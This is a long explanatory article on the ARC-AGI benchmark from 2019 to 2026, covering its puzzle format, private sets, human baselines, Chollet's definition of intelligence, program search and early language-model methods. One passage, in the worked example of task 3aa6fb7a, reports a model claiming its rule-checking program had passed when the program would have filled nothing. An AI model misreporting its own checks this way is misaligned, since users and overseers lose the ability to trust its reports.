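# ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026: a reasoning benchmark said to resist scaling, and how its three versions fell

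## What an ARC task is and what a score means

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. The puzzles require no language or knowledge of the world. Most people can do most of them, but AI systems did far worse until 2024. The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up in April 2024, runs the tests and an annual competition.

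Chollet and the foundation presented ARC-AGI as a test that larger models and more data would not be enough to pass. To judge that claim from a score, readers need to know which puzzles the score comes from and how much it cost to run the system on them.

### One task, worked through

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the foundation's page on the first version, uses task 3aa6fb7a as its illustration. The task has two worked examples, each a pair of seven-by-seven grids. In the first input, two L-shapes of three light-blue cells lie on an empty background. The output is the same grid with a dark-blue cell added in the notch of each L, completing a two-by-two square. The second example has three Ls in the input and three dark-blue cells in the output. The task doesn't state the rule in words. A person infers from the two pairs that the notch of every L should be filled with dark blue and the rest left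 alone.

Then comes the test input, with four Ls. Here it is beside the correct output, with A for light blue, B for dark blue and a dot for an empty cell:

```
test input         correct output
. . . . . A A      . . . . . A A
A A . . . . A      A A . . . B A
A . . . . . .      A B . . . . .
. . . A . . .      . . . A B . .
. . . A A . .      . . . A A . .
. A . . . . .      B A . . . . .
A A . . . . .      A A . . . . .
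```

The L at the left edge has its notch at the bottom right, an orientation that no L in either example has. A solver that had stored only the orientations from the examples would miss it.

The grids are also in geometor's *004 • History*, a developer's log of a language model working on this task in December 2024. The model described the filled corner correctly in English, then wrote a program to check its rule. The program fills a cell only if the cell's two light-blue neighbours share an edge. Around a notch, those neighbours touch only at a corner, so the program would have filled nothing, yet the model reported that the check had passed. ARC scores only the output grid, so the English description earns nothing.

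*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) set the format. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, in up to 10 colours, and a task has 3.3 examples on average and usually one test input. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and gets no credit if any cell is wrong. A solver should need only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge priors, basic notions that people are thought to have from infancy: objects hold together and can be counted, shapes have symmetries and insides, and agents pursue goals.

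Chollet allowed three attempts per test input, with only "correct" or "incorrect" as feedback, to account for slightly ambiguous tasks and slips in filling in the grid. The foundation's later competitions allow two. The scoring also differs slightly. In 2019 a task with two test inputs counted as solved only if both answers were right, whereas the 2026 rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, average over the individual test outputs.

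### Public, semi-private and private sets

Chollet divided his original 1,000 tasks into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that were kept private. Private tasks are needed because a developer who can see a puzzle can solve it personally and write the solution into the program, and a language model may have read the answer online during training.

Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there to test them. The foundation requires the companies to agree to keep no data, but it concedes that some leakage is possible. Since mid-2024 it has therefore used a separate "semi-private" set to test these models. It uses the fully private tasks only in the competition, where entrants' programs run offline.

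| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Building and training systems |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Commercial models; for ARC-AGI-2, also interim competition standings |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Final competition results |

Mixing up the sets has misled even specialists. *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, recounts how two AI researchers announced in 2024 that a method using OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 51%, far above the record of 34%. The 51% score came from the public evaluation set, while the record was set on the private one.

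ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* shows how much that can matter by comparing the same systems' scores on two sets. Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 competition, scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14% and GPT-4o from 9% to 5%. The GPT-4o method from Mitchell's story did not fall, scoring 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize could not say whether the drops came from small sets, answers in the models' training data, methods overfitted to the public examples, or easier public tasks.

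For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between the evaluation sets. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder. When ARC Prize checks an outside submission, it accepts a gap between public and semi-private scores of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Private tasks also become less secret the more they are used. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that the competitions from 2020 to 2024 gave entrants about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Entrants can learn a little from each score about what works on those particular tasks. A set of 100 tasks is also a small sample. A system that can solve half of all such puzzles could easily score 45% or 55% on a given hundred, and ARC Prize reports a single run for each model, not an average.

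### The competition, the leaderboard and the price of an answer

The annual competition takes place on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Entries run without internet access, which rules out commercial models such as GPT or Gemini, though entrants may use models whose weights they can download. The computing budget is small: ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed it in June 2026 as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top entry of 2025 cost about 20 cents a task. To win money, entrants must publish their code, and since 2025 they have had to share it before seeing their final score.

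Commercial models appear on a different list, the Verified Leaderboard. ARC Prize runs them on the semi-private set and caps spending at $10,000 a run, 200 times the Kaggle budget. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model receives the task and returns a grid. By default, it cannot run code or search the web. ARC Prize tests only commercial services with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with many paying customers has less reason to tune its model to one test. It also accepts donations from AI labs whose models it tests. It discloses these donations, and under its policy sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks.

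The leaderboard shows the cost per task beside each score for two reasons. First, spending more on computation can substitute for insight. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that, with no limit on computation, one could solve ARC-AGI by brute force, trying every program in a small language of grid operations until one fits the examples. Second, Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Under that definition, a high score at great expense is a weaker result than the same score at low cost.

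The cost figure also has limitations. ARC Prize computes it from retail prices, so a price cut makes a model look more efficient. The figure also leaves out the cost of training, which is a large omission in a dispute about whether scale helps. The foundation's rules for outside submissions don't limit what a developer spends on training, and a model that was expensive to train looks cheap if it answers in one pass.

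### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize describes its tasks as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least one of the people tested solved each task, not that people score 100%. For ARC-AGI-1, Chollet gave the tasks to three people with high IQs who did not confer, and each task was solved by at least one of them. Two people who took the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task.

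For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more broadly. It recruited 407 people from varied professions and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. It kept a candidate task only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two tries. Every task in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two of the 2 to 10 people who tried it. The 100% human score therefore reflects how the tasks were selected, since the foundation excluded any that nobody could solve. Averaged by task, 75% of human attempts succeeded.

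*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) has the best figures on how well ordinary people do on ARC-AGI-1. The New York University team recruited 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five tasks chosen at random from the 800 public ones. About ten people tried each task.

| Attempts allowed | Average score, training tasks | Average score, public evaluation tasks |
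|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The two-attempt row is the one to compare with AI scores under the later rules. For 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution within three attempts, so the human score on the same data is nearly 99% or about 60%, depending on what one counts.

These averages are uncertain. A quarter of the participants on the evaluation tasks quit before finishing. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Participants were paid $10, plus a $1 bonus that depended on one randomly chosen task, so they had little reason to persist with a hard puzzle. LeGris and colleagues say that different pay or different participants might have produced different results. Nobody has published a comparable average for the hidden ARC-AGI-1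 tasks, which were used for the AI scores that matter.

Mitchell links the 85% threshold for the competition's main prize to an earlier New York University estimate of human accuracy, 84%, but that estimate came from only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set. A system that scores 85% does much better than the average online worker and much worse than the two people who took the private tasks, and either comparison could support a headline about "human level".

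### Three ways to use more computation

"Scaling" can refer to several things, and the argument over ARC depends on keeping them apart.

Pretraining scaling means training a larger model on more data, which was the main way developers improved language models through the early 2020s. In pretraining, a model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Chollet and the foundation said this kind of scaling would not be enough. Models trained this way answer a question in one pass, with little computation, and the leaderboard lists them as "Base LLMs" (large language models).

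Test-time compute is the computation a system does while answering. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, but the system writes out a long chain of reasoning, or produces many candidate answers and picks among them. The amount of computation varies greatly. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a line through each model's results at different reasoning settings, and these lines typically flatten as the reasoning gets longer.

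Test-time training changes a model's weights separately for each puzzle. The system makes many variants of the task's two or three examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trains briefly on them before answering the test input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* explains that the variants are needed because a couple of examples are too few to fit a network to. The method requires access to the weights, which the makers of most commercial models do not give. It has succeeded mainly on Kaggle, where it produced the top scores of both 2024 and 2025.

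## 2019: the argument that skill is not intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* introduces the puzzles only in its last part. Most of its 64 pages are about what anyone can conclude about a system's intelligence from a test score. Chollet thought a score on a known task supports almost no conclusion, because developers can raise it without making the system any better at learning. He designed ARC to prevent this.

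### Buying skill

In Chollet's account, developers can "buy" skill in two ways. One is to put their own knowledge into the program. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Evans had worked out the general form of the puzzles and coded a method for solving them, so Chollet would credit him, not the program, with passing the test.

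The other way is to supply enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. The system could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using a general ability that could have been used to learn something else. That inference fails for a machine that reached the same level in another way. Chollet concluded that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

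The writer Pamela McCorduck had observed that whenever a computer managed something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet's argument can sound like another case of moving the goalposts, but he answered that this complaint confuses a process with its product. Researchers used intelligence to build the chess program, and the program is what they produced. His answer works well for a program whose rules people wrote, but less well for a system that found its own method. With such a system, the dispute is about how much it learned and from how little, a quantity Chollet tried to define.

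### The definition and its formula

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills applies only to tasks that the system has not prepared for. He wrote it in the notation of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Schematically, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

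$$\text{expected value of}\;\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on the task.
- Generalization difficulty, between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution that training does not supply. Suppose the shortest program that solves the task is 100 bits long. If someone who already has the best solution to the training material still needs 60 more bits, the difficulty is 0.6. If the training solution works unchanged, the difficulty is practically zero.
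- Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system before training starts.
- Experience is the useful information the system receives during training. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does information that the system has already absorbed. A slow learner that needs the same lesson twice pays for it twice.

The definition uses an "expected value" because a system could go through many different courses of training, which Chollet calls curricula, each with some probability. The full measure then averages over all the tasks in a chosen scope.

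Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, at the same difficulty, and both start with priors of 1. The first needs 1 unit of experience and the second needs 9. Let S be skill times difficulty, which is the same for both. Dividing S by the sum of priors and experience gives S/2 for the first system and S/10 for the second. The first therefore scores five times as high, although their test results would be the same. The units are only for illustration. On Chollet's scale, priors of 1 would mean that the system contained the whole solution from the start.

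Chollet's formula also accounts for the developer's knowledge, using a version of generalization difficulty that leaves out whatever the developer built in. A chess program that contains a winning method from the start faces no difficulty in this sense, so it scores zero however well it plays.

The formula counts only information, so a system could spend a week of computing time on one puzzle without lowering its score. Chollet mentioned computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that one might want to count, and the cost per task on the ARC leaderboard is a measure of this kind. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, reports that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. That supports Chollet's point that accuracy alone leaves out something important. But the survey compares running costs, and a system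 that is cheap to run may have needed far more training data than an expensive one.

### Guidelines for a fair test

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, so Chollet also wrote guidelines for a test that would follow it indirectly. Such a test assumes the same priors for every test-taker, limits their experience and uses tasks that are new to them. If those conditions hold, a higher score has to come from better learning. An ARC score measures only skill, the first term of the formula, so how well it indicates intelligence depends on whether those conditions held.

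Chollet took the priors from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology associated with Elizabeth Spelke. In ARC, objects persist when noise or another object covers them, and they affect each other by contact, as when a diagonal line rebounds from a red obstacle in one task. The grids don't show time passing, but people can often read the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line turning at obstacles to reach a target. Quantities in the tasks stay below about 10.

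Chollet left out language and pictures of real things because they would reward what a test-taker had already learned. People already have Core Knowledge, but a program's developer has to code it in or find a way for the program to learn it.

Machine-learning researchers normally test a system on data that it hasn't seen. Chollet called this system-centric generalization and considered it too weak, because the developer may have seen similar cases and prepared the system for them. He asked for developer-aware generalization, in which neither the system nor its developer has met the situation before. This is why ARC has private tasks and why he rejected benchmarks such as CoinRun, which test a system on unseen levels of a video game. The developers know the game and have the program that generates the levels, so they can produce as much practice material as they like.

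Two of the guidelines, both about experience, mattered a great deal for ARC. Chollet wrote that tasks should not make it easy to generate new data, since a developer could then raise a system's score by training it on unlimited examples. He also wrote that practice in advance should not help, as in a game that nobody can train for before the session begins. Most ARC tasks are therefore handmade. If one program had generated them all, it would probably have been simple, and anyone who reconstructed it could have solved every task.

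Writing tasks by hand does not guarantee either condition. Chollet relied on the space of possible tasks being too open to define, since it includes anything that pairs of grids can express using only Core Knowledge. But a developer who wants practice material only needs to cover the parts of that space that help with the hidden tasks. Researchers did later train models on generated puzzles, as in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025).

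### What Chollet claimed about deep learning in 2019

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was already the dominant method in AI. Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, no machine-learning method of the time, deep learning included, looked able to make headway on ARC, because it requires broad generalization, offers only a few examples per task, and tests systems on tasks that are absent from the training set. The paper's closing summary makes the claim more bluntly, without that qualifier, but it too refers only to "current" techniques.

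Chollet used "broad generalization" to mean handling a whole category of tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not foresee. He contrasted it with local generalization, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind after dense training on that kind, as when a network trained on many labelled photographs sorts new ones into cats and dogs. He placed the deep learning of 2019 at the local level but allowed that methods derived from it might later generalize more broadly. To show that, he said, researchers would have to measure how strongly a system generalizes, since beating people at a game using unlimited data would not be enough.

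So the 2019 claim was that existing methods fail. It was not a forecast that larger networks would go on failing.

The failure also had practical causes. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)*, a commentary from February 2020, describes what happened when its author tried to apply standard networks. A typical image classifier has an input and an output of fixed size, while ARC grids change size even within a task. Networks also learn by gradually reducing an error, and a grid with one wrong cell has a very small error but earns no credit. The commentary reproduces a tweet from the same month in which Chollet said he believed someone smart and motivated could, in a few weeks, build a program that solved about 5–10% of the hidden tasks.

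The approach Chollet expected to work was program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that meets a specification. In ARC, the specification is the set of example pairs. He sketched the solver in four steps:

1. Write a small programming language whose basic commands express Core Knowledge. For the L-shape task, it might have commands for finding connected shapes, completing a square and choosing a colour.
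2. Combine the commands into candidate programs that turn each example input into its output, reusing pieces that had worked on other tasks.
3. Rank the candidates, for instance by simplicity or by how much they resemble programs that solved the training tasks. Chollet warned that the simplest program to fit the examples would not always be right.
4. Run the best three on the test input, one for each permitted attempt.

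He considered the language the crucial part and thought creating it would be critical to progress towards general AI. He still saw a role for neural networks. Two years earlier, in the Keras Blog's *The future of deep learning*, he had described future models as programs that would use neural layers for pattern recognition and ordinary code for reasoning and search.

Chollet also predicted that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI with a handful of demonstrations, for a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He argued that people's results on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at other mental work. This is an odd argument, because he warns in the same paper against applying inferences about people to machines, as with chess. He called the prediction highly speculative and said it might prove entirely wrong, especially if ARC turned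 out to have unforeseen shortcuts.

Chollet listed several weaknesses in the test. ARC does not measure how much generalization each task requires. Nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC. A thousand tasks might overlap enough for a program to solve them without intelligence. He planned public competitions partly to test this, because he expected competitors to find any shortcut quickly. It was also uncertain what knowledge is innate in people, and whether ARC captured it correctly.

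The last weakness was that each answer is marked simply right or wrong. Chollet suggested an interactive alternative in which the test-taker would request new inputs, propose an answer to each and receive feedback, until it could reliably solve any input for that task. Its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed. This would be much closer to the formula than ARC was, because it would measure experience directly.

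### The stronger claim about scaling

The claim that scaling would not work is older than ARC. In May 2017, in the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet wrote that adding layers and training data "can only superficially palliate" the limits of deep learning. He argued that each layer applies a smooth geometric transformation, so the whole network can only learn a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs, and it needs examples that densely cover the range of inputs. Most programs, he argued, either can't be expressed as such a mapping or can't be learned that way. In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few.

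One of his examples, on the Keras Blog, was that even with millions of product descriptions paired with the matching source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a new description and write the software. Language models now do this routinely. Their success shows that an argument from the smoothness of neural networks was a poor guide to what later models would do. It doesn't show that scale alone was enough, because their architecture and training also differ from those of 2017 models.

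Chollet made a similar prediction about language models in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3. He expected larger versions to write increasingly plausible text, but did not think more layers and data would make it reliably factual or consistent.

The claim became a public challenge on 11 June 2024, when Chollet and Knoop launched their prize. In its announcement, ARC Prize (2024) said that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) had stalled and that language models memorize patterns of reasoning instead of reasoning. It added that more training data lets developers "buy" results on tests that reward memorization, repeating the 2019 argument in the same terms. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Francois Chollet* (2024), released that day, Chollet compared a language model to a database of memorized programs and said that enlarging it would not increase the system's intelligence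 "one bit". He also called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI because they were drawing resources away from every other approach (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024).

His target was pretraining scaling. In December 2024, ARC Prize (2024) described the view it had opposed as the belief that language models would reach AGI through ever larger models and training sets. ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024), from September, calls "new ideas are needed" a hypothesis and says the organizers had put up more than $1 million to prove it wrong.

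The three statements have to be tested against different evidence. The 2019 claim covered only the methods of its time, so a neural network that did well on ARC after 2019 would not refute it. To refute the 2024 claim, a model would have to do well because it was larger and had seen more data, without a new method of training or answering. The 2017 argument is the most open to refutation, because it concerns what smooth networks can learn at all.

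### Objections to the definition

Some of the criticism is mathematical. Generalization difficulty, priors and experience all depend on the length of the shortest program that produces an object. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a column written as a dialogue, Gurevich (2024) points out that no algorithm can calculate this length for every object, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin.

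The lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes them by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but the constant can greatly change a ratio. Gurevich takes a task whose solution is 100 units long, of which training leaves 1 to be found, so the difficulty is 1/100. In another language, both lengths might be a million units greater. The difficulty would then be 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, which would make the task nearly the hardest possible instead of nearly the easiest.

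The numbers are extreme, but ARC is vulnerable to the problem because its rules are short. In a language with a built-in command for completing a square, the rule for the L-shape task takes a line or two. Without that command it takes many more lines, and the share of the rule that a solver has to discover also changes.

One reply is to agree on a single language with as little built-in knowledge as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle, though it doesn't make the lengths computable. He is fairly mild in his verdict, saying that researchers often use this branch of mathematics as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on it. ARC has indeed never used the formula for scoring, but this leaves it without a theoretical measure of difficulty. Nobody can calculate how much harder one version is than another, or how much of the difficulty remains for a system that has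 practised on similar puzzles.

Other critics doubt that the definition describes intelligence. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told Gurevich that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Others have asked whether it covers creativity. Chollet had conceded in 2019 that his definition did not capture every facet of intelligence, and said that he wanted one researchers could act on, which answers the complaint about creativity. Answering Valiant would require evidence that systems which learn efficiently by this measure are also good at something else people care about, and Chollet had listed that evidence as missing.

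*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, objects that Chollet's definition is tied so closely to one kind of puzzle that ARC may measure aptitude for those puzzles. This is a stronger objection to ARC than to the definition, which doesn't mention grid puzzles. Chollet proposed other tests that would fit the definition equally well. In one, a developer trains a system on a video game, and an examiner then measures how much experience the system needs to master variants of the game that the developer has never seen.

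The same work notes that Chollet's definition leaves out whether a system sets its own goals. A system that learned every assigned task very efficiently but never chose one for itself would still count as highly intelligent. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants "general intelligence" to include.

Even within ARC, a correct answer may be weak evidence that the system has acquired a skill, because a solver can usually pass a task by producing one correct grid. *PotARCin* (2026) argues from Chollet's definition that if the skill is the rule behind the examples, a system that has acquired it should be able to reuse it in closely related applications, and that the ordinary ARC score doesn't measure whether it can.

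## 2020 to 2024: program search, weak language models and the first ARC Prize

In 2020 Kaggle hosted the first of Chollet's planned public competitions, with $20,000 in prizes. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the series' third version, 913 teams entered and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, a Weights & Biases commentary on the contest, gives the winner's score as 21 tasks out of 100. According to the commentary, the organizers had been confident nobody would reach 20. It also criticizes the contest's design because entrants could see their scores on all 100 tasks during the contest, and the organizers held back no other tasks for the final ranking.

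### How program search works

The winning program, Icecuber, tried chains of operations from a handwritten library until one chain fitted every example, without using any deep learning. Chollet had sketched broadly this approach in 2019.

A toy version shows the idea. Suppose the library has four operations: *crop* cuts the grid down to its largest shape, *mirror* flips it left to right, *turn* rotates it a quarter turn clockwise, and *recolour* swaps two colours. In one puzzle, the output is the largest shape, mirrored:

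```
input          after crop     after crop, mirror
. . . . .      A A            A A
. A A . .      A .            . A
. A . . .
. . . . B
```

The search first tries the four one-step programs, and none works. It then tries the 16 two-step programs and finds *crop, mirror*. It also finds *crop, turn*, which gives the same output here because this L is symmetrical. A second example with a lopsided shape would rule out *crop, turn*, which is one reason ARC tasks have several examples.

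With four operations, there are 64 three-step programs and 256 four-step ones. In general, a library of *b* operations gives *b*ⁿ programs of *n* steps. Chollet said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that people searching for ARC programs tend to use 100 to 200 operations. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs, a million three-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones. Each extra step multiplies the work by 100, so a computer 100 times as fast can search only one step deeper in the same time.

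A developer can shorten the programs by adding more powerful operations, such as one that completes a square. But each addition gives the search more operations to try at every step, and the developer has to guess which ones the hidden tasks will need. Much of the solver's score therefore comes from the developer's knowledge of the puzzles, which is the problem Chollet had described in 2019.

Different libraries covered different tasks. Mitchell notes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the two best entries of 2020 scored 31% when combined. In September 2024, ARC Prize (2024) reviewed the contest data and concluded that brute force could solve more than half of all ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It called this a flaw because the test was supposed to reward adapting to something new.

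Program search remained the usual approach for about three years. Lab42, a Swiss AI lab, ran two more contests, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By the end of 2023 the record on the private set was 34%.

### Early language-model scores

OpenAI released GPT-3 at about the time of the 2020 contest. Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it scored zero on the public tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports later scores of near zero for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. ARC Prize offered these scores as evidence against scaling pretraining, and contrasted them with the roughly 50% that simple enumeration of programs could have reached years earlier.

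The trend from 0% to 5% mixes two sets of tasks, since GPT-3's zero came from public tasks and GPT-4o's 5% from the semi-private set.

Scores also depended on how researchers presented the grids. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which presented whole tasks as text, gave scores of 10.6% on the combined public tasks and 6.75% on the harder ones. When other researchers translated the grids into verbal descriptions, GPT-3 solved 20% of the training tasks. Given a list of the objects in each grid, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easiest tasks.

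These results suggest that the models failed partly because they read grids badly. Chollet disagreed. He said a language model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks could solve small variations of them, so it could evidently read the grids and represent the rules. He thought it lacked the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule.

*Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) compared several models and found that larger ones consistently beat smaller ones, although even the best did poorly. Fine-tuning on ARC tasks improved the models it was tried on, but they still scored below 10%. Scaling pretraining therefore helped a little, but the evidence supported the claim that it was a very slow way to solve ARC.

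### The launch of the ARC Prize

In June 2024, Chollet and Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes, including $500,000 for the first team to score 85% on the private set. The foundation raised the 85% prize to $600,000 in September. Another $100,000 would go to the year's best scores and papers whether or not anyone reached 85%. Entrants had 12 hours on one Nvidia P100 graphics processor for 100 tasks, or about seven minutes per task.

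ARC Prize stated the hypothesis in its launch announcement: "More scale will not enable LLMs to learn new skills." It called for new architectures or algorithms that could learn at test time, and complained that a mistaken belief in scaling was influencing regulation. Knoop said in the interview that he didn't expect anyone to win that year and thought ARC would take years to solve.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether a score of 80% by the biggest model a year later would show that language models were on track for AGI. Chollet doubted it would happen and said that if it did, he would want to know how the model had done it. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory, he said. He would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data.

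Patel pointed out that many believers in scaling also expected to need more computation at test time or some reinforcement learning, which they saw as a fairly simple addition to a large pretrained model. Chollet replied that it was not a technical detail: "It is everything." Both sides could accept that a frozen model answering in one pass would fail. They disagreed about how much was missing, and a high score from a large model with such an addition would not settle that disagreement.

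### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

The first serious reply came within a week. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had started a few days before Patel recorded the interview, after a colleague insisted that language models could surely beat the record. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes about six days of work on the following method:

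1. Show GPT-4o the task as images and as several kinds of text, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that change. Add handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. The whole prompt is about 30,000 tokens long.
2. Ask GPT-4o to work out the rule and write it as a Python program. Do this about 5,000 times.
3. Run the programs on the examples and pick the 12 most promising. Show GPT-4o what each one produced and what it should have produced, and collect about 3,000 revised versions.
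4. Keep the programs that get every example right, run them on the test input and submit the three most common answers.

This method solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks with three attempts per task, and 48% with two. The standard error was about five percentage points. On easier tasks from the training set, it scored 72%.

Greenblatt also reported how the score rose as he improved the method:

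| Version | Programs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. Greenblatt estimated that the best prompt without revision would have needed 100,000 programs per task to reach 50%, and that even with revision, reaching 70% would have taken about two million. The number of programs needed still grew exponentially with the score, as in the 2020 search, but GPT-4o started much closer to the right program than a blind search would.

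The method did not clearly set a record. Commenters pointed out that earlier competition programs had scored as well or better on the public tasks, and Greenblatt said he wouldn't have claimed the record had he known. The organizers responded in ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* that only private-set scores were official. According to ARC Prize, the version they later checked on the semi-private set used 2,048 programs per task. It did as well there as on the public tasks, which made it unlikely that GPT-4o had simply memorized the answers.

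Greenblatt argued that, given this result, three claims could not all be true: that solving half of these tasks requires at least a little learning on each task, that choosing among a few thousand programs is not itself learning in the usual sense, and that language models never learn while answering. He rejected the third claim, which was Chollet's. If GPT-4o had not picked up something about the rule from the examples, a few thousand guesses would almost never have included a correct program. He predicted that ARC would be one of many benchmarks that "just gets solved by scale", provided the models also had suitable tools and prompts.

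Chollet, whom a commenter quoted under the post, answered that generating many programs and checking each by running it is program synthesis. In his view, the neural network guides the search and the exact check makes up for its errors, so Greenblatt had built the kind of hybrid that Chollet had been recommending. Greenblatt replied that if adding a Python interpreter was enough to make a system a hybrid, the claim that hybrids were necessary wasn't very interesting. The commenter said a language model would refute that claim if it received the puzzles as prompts and returned correct grids without an interpreter.

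The scores partly support both sides. GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks when asked directly and 42% in ARC Prize's check of Greenblatt's method. Pretraining was the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from Greenblatt's engineering and more computation at test time. But the method needed a model that could already write plausible programs, an ability that came from pretraining. Running it with a smaller or older model would have helped separate the effect of pretraining from that of the method, but Greenblatt reported results only for GPT-4o.

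Mitchell objected instead that so much computation and prompt-writing violated the spirit of ARC, and she doubted that the method did any abstraction. She compared it to chess computers, which examine enormous numbers of moves, while good human players examine few because they understand the position. Greenblatt had conceded that he used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier entrants. He also thought GPT-4o was held back by things other than reasoning, especially its vision, because it could not reliably read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12.

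Knoop opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI. Greenblatt's understanding was that Knoop did so because he thought language models would not scale. If so, Greenblatt wrote, it mattered a great deal whether Knoop was right about scaling.

Later in the year, Jeremy Berman got a better result with a more selective search, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. He had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions, tested them on the examples and put the best ones into new prompts, over several generations. With at most 500 functions per task, the method scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for the same model when asked directly. Berman and Greenblatt used different models, so comparing their scores does not show how much of the improvement came from the evolutionary search.

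### Test-time training, step by step

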